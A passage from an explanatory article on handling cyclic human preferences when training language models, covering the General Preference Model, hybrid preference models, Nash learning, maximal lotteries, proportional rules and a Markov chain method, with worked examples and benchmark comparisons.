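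After training, NVIDIA still uses a ring to choose among a model's finished attempts at a task. The model itself compares each attempt with its two neighbours in a randomly ordered ring, then compares the two attempts with the best results against all the others. With five attempts, this covers eight or nine of the ten possible pairs. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, this method raised the success rate from 62.7 to 71.9 per cent.

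### Pairing answers for human annotators

Reducing the number of comparisons matters even more when people make them. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulated several ways of pairing 100 items. The simulation gave each item a true value, generated noisy choices and ties from these values, and measured how well each method's estimates correlated with the true values.

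A round robin, with items ranked by wins, reached a correlation of about 0.96 but took 4,950 comparisons. With about 550, only the Swiss formats consistently beat the usual method, which pairs items at random and fits a Bradley–Terry model. The best version of the Swiss system chose pairs with the most uncertain results, measured by

p × (1 − p)

where p is the predicted chance that the first item wins. The value is highest when p is one half. This version needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to overtake it. Repeated round robins overtook it after about 15,000.

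The Swiss system is harder to organise than random pairing because each round's pairs depend on the previous round's results. A developer using random pairs can prepare them all in advance and let annotators work through them in any order.

The simulation had no human annotators, and since every item had a true value, any cycle in the choices was a mistake. Real preferences could cause the pairing rule to choose poorly. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 90 per cent to 10. Scores fitted to equal numbers of comparisons would predict an even split for each pair, as they would for any balanced cycle. The rule would then rate these comparisons as the most informative, even though the annotators had already given a clear answer to each.

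## Methods that keep the cycle

A developer can also leave a cycle in the data and train on it. This requires a preference model that can predict that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The developer must also train the language model toward a goal other than the highest score, because no answer in the cycle beats all the others.

### Predicting pairs instead of scoring answers

The simplest replacement for a reward model is a model that takes a prompt and two answers and outputs the probability that a person would prefer the first. Its predictions needn't be consistent from pair to pair, so it can learn a cycle as easily as a ranking.

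*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two drawbacks of predicting preferences from pairs of answers. Swapping the two answers can change the prediction, even if the developer shuffled their order during training. Comparing every pair among 100 answers also takes 4,950 predictions, while a reward model scores each answer once.

Their General Preference Model avoids both problems. It reads each answer once and turns it into a vector, which in the simplest version is an arrow of length one on a flat surface. To compare A with B, the program rotates A's arrow a quarter turn anticlockwise and measures how far it then points in B's direction:

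log-odds of A over B = scale × sin(angle of B − angle of A)

Answer A beats any answer whose arrow is less than half a turn anticlockwise from A's. The scale of the score depends on the prompt. Swapping A and B only reverses the score's sign, so the order of the answers doesn't affect which one wins.

Suppose A points to 0°, B to 120° and C to 240°. B is then 120° ahead of A, C of B, and A of C. The sine of 120° is 0.87, so with a scale of 0.8 the log-odds are 0.69 in each pair. Each answer therefore has a two-thirds chance of beating the next, a pattern that a reward model can only represent as a three-way tie. If all the arrows fit within half a turn, the answers form a ranking instead.

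Arrows of equal length on a flat surface can represent a cycle of three only if its log-odds could be the side lengths of a triangle. For the 100 annotators the log-odds are 1.39, 0.41 and 0.20, and the arrows can't represent their cycle because 1.39 is larger than the sum of the other two. Each extra pair of dimensions adds another surface with its own rotation, and the program sums the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough dimensions, vectors can reproduce any set of pairwise log-odds.

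### Adding a ranking score

A flat surface also cannot represent a cycle together with a fourth answer, D, that beats every answer in it. The arrows for the answers in a cycle spread all the way around, but D can beat only answers whose arrows lie in the half turn to one side of its own. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, from May 2026, makes this criticism of the General Preference Model.

Four dimensions are enough to include D, and the paper's four-dimensional construction works for a cycle of any length. The paper also argues that, for any number of dimensions, some cycle will leave no room for an answer like D, but the proof fixes the cycle's arrows in advance. The argument therefore shows that training could place the arrows badly, not that the model can't represent these cycles.

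The paper's alternative is a hybrid that adds an ordinary score to the rotating part:

log-odds of A over B = (rA − rB) + cyclic part

With a scale of 0.8, the cyclic part cannot exceed 0.8. If A, B and C have scores of 0 and D has a score of 2, D's log-odds against each of them are at least 1.2. D therefore beats each of them at least 77 per cent of the time, and the cycle among A, B and C remains.

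Training doesn't fully separate the two parts. The second part is purely cyclic only if the arrows average to zero. In one trained model, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), which is more than half as long as a single arrow, so the second part probably contained some ranking information.

Both papers tested their models on artificial cycles like those described earlier, which no annotator had expressed. On four such datasets, the General Preference Model predicted every preference correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model was right 50 to 63 per cent of the time. Any ranking gets at least one of the three pairs in a cycle of three wrong, so a reward model can't do better than 67 per cent on such a cycle.

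*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* added a fourth answer that beat the other three. Accuracy rose from 50 to 75 per cent as the models learned which answer was best, then rose further as they learned the cycle. The hybrid finished the first stage faster than a four-dimensional General Preference Model and ended up more accurate. A two-dimensional General Preference Model failed to learn the cycle. These tests show that the models can store a cycle, but they don't measure how often human data contain one.

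The paper also used RewardBench 2, a standard test in which a preference model chooses among four answers.

| Preference model | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| General Preference Model, better of two sizes | 56.40 | 70.08 |
| Hybrid, better of two sizes | 57.63 | 70.95 |

The paper gives no error bars for the hybrid's leads of 1.23 and 0.85 points. It highlights questions with several equally good answers, where the hybrid leads by 0.98 points with both base models. Every score in that category is a multiple of 1/102, so the lead is a single question. With the larger version of the hybrid, removing one of its design features raised the average score in three of six trials, by up to 0.58 points, so differences of that size may be noise.

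### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Predicting a cycle correctly still leaves open which answer to give. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, treats this as a game between two policies. A policy is a language model viewed as a set of probabilities over answers. Both policies answer the same prompt, and each tries to maximise the chance that people prefer its answer:

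maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Here π is one policy and π′ is its opponent. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing policy. The players have the same options, so an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player achieves this by choosing each move a third of the time.

Kim and colleagues note that this solution is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that Peter Fishburn analysed in 1984. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities over options that no other option or mixture beats on average. The two match exactly only when the usual penalty for drifting from the original language model is left out.

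The vote margins among the 100 annotators determine the lottery. A beats B by 60 votes, B beats C by 20, and C beats A by 10. If the opponent always answers A, the policy gains 10 votes with C and loses 60 with B, so it must use C six times as often as B to break even. If the opponent always answers B, the policy gains 60 votes with A and loses 20 with C, so it must use C three times as often as A. The probabilities are therefore 2/9 for A, 1/9 for B and 6/9 for C.

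| Opponent's answer | Policy's average share of the votes |
|---|---|
| Always A | (2 × 50 + 1 × 20 + 6 × 55) / 9 = 50% |
| Always B | (2 × 80 + 1 × 50 + 6 × 40) / 9 = 50% |
| Always C | (2 × 45 + 1 × 60 + 6 × 50) / 9 = 50% |

The Bradley–Terry scores rank A first, but the lottery picks C three times as often as A. This is because only B beats C, and B loses to A so heavily that the lottery can rarely pick it.

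Unlike fitted scores, the lottery doesn't depend on how often annotators compared each pair, provided the vote shares are accurate. Adding near-copies doesn't distort it either. In the two-thirds cycle from an earlier section, adding a copy of C moved B to first place in the Bradley–Terry scores. The lottery still gives A and B a third each, and C and its copy can share the remaining third.

Liu and colleagues prove that, when no pair ties, the solution is a single answer if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. If a policy always gives an answer that loses to another, the opponent can give the one that beats it. If one answer beats all the others, any policy that sometimes gives something else loses to a policy that always gives the winner. A cycle among the other answers then doesn't change the solution. Without ties, a mixed solution includes at least three answers, because if it had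 only two, one would beat the other.

Developers approach the equilibrium through self-play. In each round, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, and the preference model estimates how often each would beat the others. Training then makes the answers with high win rates more likely. The opponent in the next round is the updated model, so an answer that did well at first can win less often as answers that beat it become more common.

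### Groups and proportional influence

A maximal lottery can still ignore a large minority. If there are only two answers and 51 of 100 annotators prefer A, the lottery always gives A.

Group-based methods keep different people's preferences separate. One approach chooses the policy that makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. Suppose each of the 100 annotators gets two points for their favourite answer, one for their second choice and none for their last. The best policy by this standard gives each answer a third of the time. All four groups then average one point, even though one has 40 members and another has five.

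This approach requires knowing who belongs to which group. Pairwise votes alone can't reveal the groups, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of training methods. Suppose that 45 annotators had ranked the answers A, B, C; 15 had ranked them B, C, A; 35 had ranked them C, A, B; and 5 had ranked them C, B, A. The votes would still be 80–20, 60–40 and 55–45, but C would be the favourite of 40 people instead of 35, and B of 15 instead of 20.

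Kim and colleagues use the votes to limit how many annotators can have each answer as their favourite. Everyone whose favourite is C must prefer it to B, and only 40 annotators do, so at most 40 can have C as their favourite. The limits for A and B, found the same way, are 45 and 20. Their rule makes each answer's probability proportional to its limit, which gives 42.9 per cent for A, 19.0 for B and 38.1 for C. Under either set of rankings, each answer's probability is at least 95 per cent of its share of first choices.

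The guarantee is weaker when there are many answers. Kim and colleagues show that no method based on pairwise votes can guarantee every answer more than 2/M of its share of first choices, where M is the number of answers, so the limit for 20 answers is 10 per cent.

A proportional rule also can't choose the Condorcet winner every time. With a 51–49 split between two answers, it gives the less popular one 49 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that shifts probability towards the answers with the highest limits. At its extreme, the rule always gives the answer whose worst head-to-head result is better than any other answer's worst, which for the 100 annotators is A.

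They tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The purely proportional version beat a randomly chosen film 60 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for RLHF and 77 per cent for Nash learning. But it gave every film at least 49 per cent of its share of first choices, while the other two gave some people's favourites no chance. RLHF has an advantage in win rate because it picks the film with the highest Borda score, which by definition does best against a random opponent.

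The differences were smaller when a language model was trained to answer in styles that different groups prefer. The proportional version beat the original model 84.0 per cent of the time. Direct preference optimisation, which assumes the Bradley–Terry model but trains without a separate reward model, beat it 84.8 per cent of the time. The proportional version gave each group at least 50 per cent of its proportional share, against 38 per cent for direct preference optimisation. An AI model supplied the preferences and classified the answers, which made these figures less precise.

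### The Markov chain approach

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that Nash learning is too pessimistic, because it prepares for the strongest possible opponent. They propose refining one answer repeatedly instead. Starting from an answer x, their method draws the next answer y with a probability proportional to

original probability of y × exp(U(x, y))

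where U(x, y) measures how strongly people prefer y to x. The next answer may be the same as the current one. After many steps, the probability of each answer settles to a fixed value. Google's original method for ranking web pages was based on a similar idea.

Suppose U is the log-odds of y over x, and the 100 annotators' three answers start out equally likely. From A, the method stays at A about 40 per cent of the time, moves to B 10 per cent and to C 49 per cent. In the long run, it gives A 42 per cent of the time, C 34 per cent and B 24 per cent.

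The table compares this method with the others. The first two rows use log-odds as payoffs and a penalty weight of 1 for drifting from the original model.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF using the ranking part as rewards | 47.3% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| Nash learning with a penalty | 43.7% | 21.7% | 34.6% |
| Markov chain | 42.3% | 23.8% | 33.9% |
| Proportional rule | 42.9% | 19.0% | 38.1% |
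| Maximal lottery | 22.2% | 11.1% | 66.7% |

The penalty greatly changes the result of Nash learning. With a weight of 1, A is still the most common answer, and C overtakes it only when the weight falls below about a third.

Koriyama and Liang prove that Nash learning and the Markov chain give nearly the same result when the cyclic part of the preferences is small. The first step of either method is practically the same as ordinary RLHF, and the cyclic part begins to matter in the second step. In the example, the Markov chain gives C 30 per cent of the time after one step and 34 per cent after two, which is close to the final value. Koriyama and Liang suggest that two steps may be enough to get most of the benefit when training is expensive.

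The paper also proves that the chain settles faster when preferences are closer to a ranking. For the 100 annotators, the circulating part of the log-odds is 0.66, and the paper's formula guarantees that the chain's distance from its final probabilities shrinks by at least a third at each step.

### Facts, stability and cost

Giving different answers at random makes more sense when a prompt asks for a wedding toast than when it asks for the date of an event. If majorities prefer the correct date to every alternative, it is the Condorcet winner and a maximal lottery always selects it. But if mistakes put the correct date in a cycle, the lottery will sometimes select a wrong one. If A were the only correct answer in the example, the lottery would be wrong 78 per cent of the time, while deleting the weakest majority would put A first. A developer could restrict lotteries to matters of taste,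 but would then need a way to identify those prompts.

A small change in the votes can also change the lottery abruptly. If six of the annotators who ranked the answers C, A, B had put A ahead of C, A would have beaten C 51–49 and become the Condorcet winner. A's probability would have risen from 22 to 100 per cent under the lottery, but only from 43 to 46 per cent under the proportional rule.

Self-play may not settle on the equilibrium either. The guarantees in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* apply to the average of the policies from all rounds, not to the last policy. The possible error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The experiments in both papers ran for only three rounds and tested the latest policy. Raheja and Pochhi describe a newer method, EGPO, whose latest policy converges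 to the equilibrium.

The General Preference Model and the hybrid read each answer once, so compute is less of an obstacle than it was for models that read two answers together. Kim and colleagues estimate that their proportional method needs about as much compute as RLHF and more than direct preference optimisation.

### Gains over ordinary reward models

A stronger objection is that keeping cycles has brought little measurable benefit. Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama model by self-play with either the General Preference Model or a Bradley–Terry model, then compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval. The General Preference Model led to a higher win rate in all 12 comparisons between the two, but also to longer answers. After an adjustment for length, its win rate was lower in 10 of the 12.

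*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports a similar experiment. The table gives the results after three rounds of the same self-play method, with AI judges scoring the answers.

| Preference model | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 2B | 40.1 | 40.9 | 8.08 |
| General Preference Model, 2B | 40.3 | 42.1 | 7.70 |
| Hybrid, 2B | 43.0 | 43.6 | 8.11 |
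| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 40.6 | 43.7 | 7.99 |
| General Preference Model, 8B | 41.1 | 41.2 | 7.55 |
| Hybrid, 8B | 40.6 | 44.6 | 8.21 |

The hybrid clearly outscores Bradley–Terry on two tests when both are built on the smaller model. With the larger model, they are level on AlpacaEval and less than a point apart on Arena-Hard.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* obtained better AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard results by changing the weights of the hybrid's two parts over time. In round t, the ranking part has a weight of 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part 1 − 1/√t. With this schedule, the smaller hybrid scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval and 46.8 on Arena-Hard. The paper attributes the gains to learning general quality first and finer preferences later. But the cyclic part has no weight in the first round and only 0.42 in the third, compared with 1.58 for the ranking part. The reverse schedule, which favours the cyclic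 part, lowered the larger hybrid's AlpacaEval score from 40.6 to 38.7. These results are also consistent with the cyclic part adding little useful information.

Such benchmarks hardly test what these methods are designed for. AlpacaEval compares a model with one fixed opponent, whereas Nash learning is meant to produce a model that no opponent beats. A fairer test would be to collect human votes on every pair of answers in sets of several, find the cycles, and check whether people prefer a policy trained with these methods to one trained with ordinary rewards.

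### The choice of lottery

A maximal lottery avoids naming an arbitrary winner, but the developer still has to choose it over other rules, and some of its properties are hard to defend. Kim and colleagues note that an answer can become less likely when its support grows. In the second set of rankings above, which produces the same votes as the first, A's majority over B would grow from 80–20 to 85–15 if the five annotators who ranked the answers C, B, A moved A ahead of B. The lottery would then give A 20 per cent of the time, down from 22 per cent, because B would become riskier to use and C would get more of the probability.

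The developer also has to choose the players' payoff. Zhang and colleagues' training method uses log-odds instead of win rates, which gives large majorities more weight. Without a penalty, this changes the lottery for the 100 annotators to 20 per cent for A, 10 per cent for B and 70 per cent for C. The votes alone don't determine which payoff is right, or whether the developer should use a proportional rule instead.

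There appears to be no public record of a deployed chatbot trained with Nash learning or a cyclic preference model, but many companies publish little about their training. The language-model experiments above used research models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Raheja and Pochhi classify four of seven common training methods, including standard RLHF and direct preference optimisation, as based on the Bradley–Terry model.
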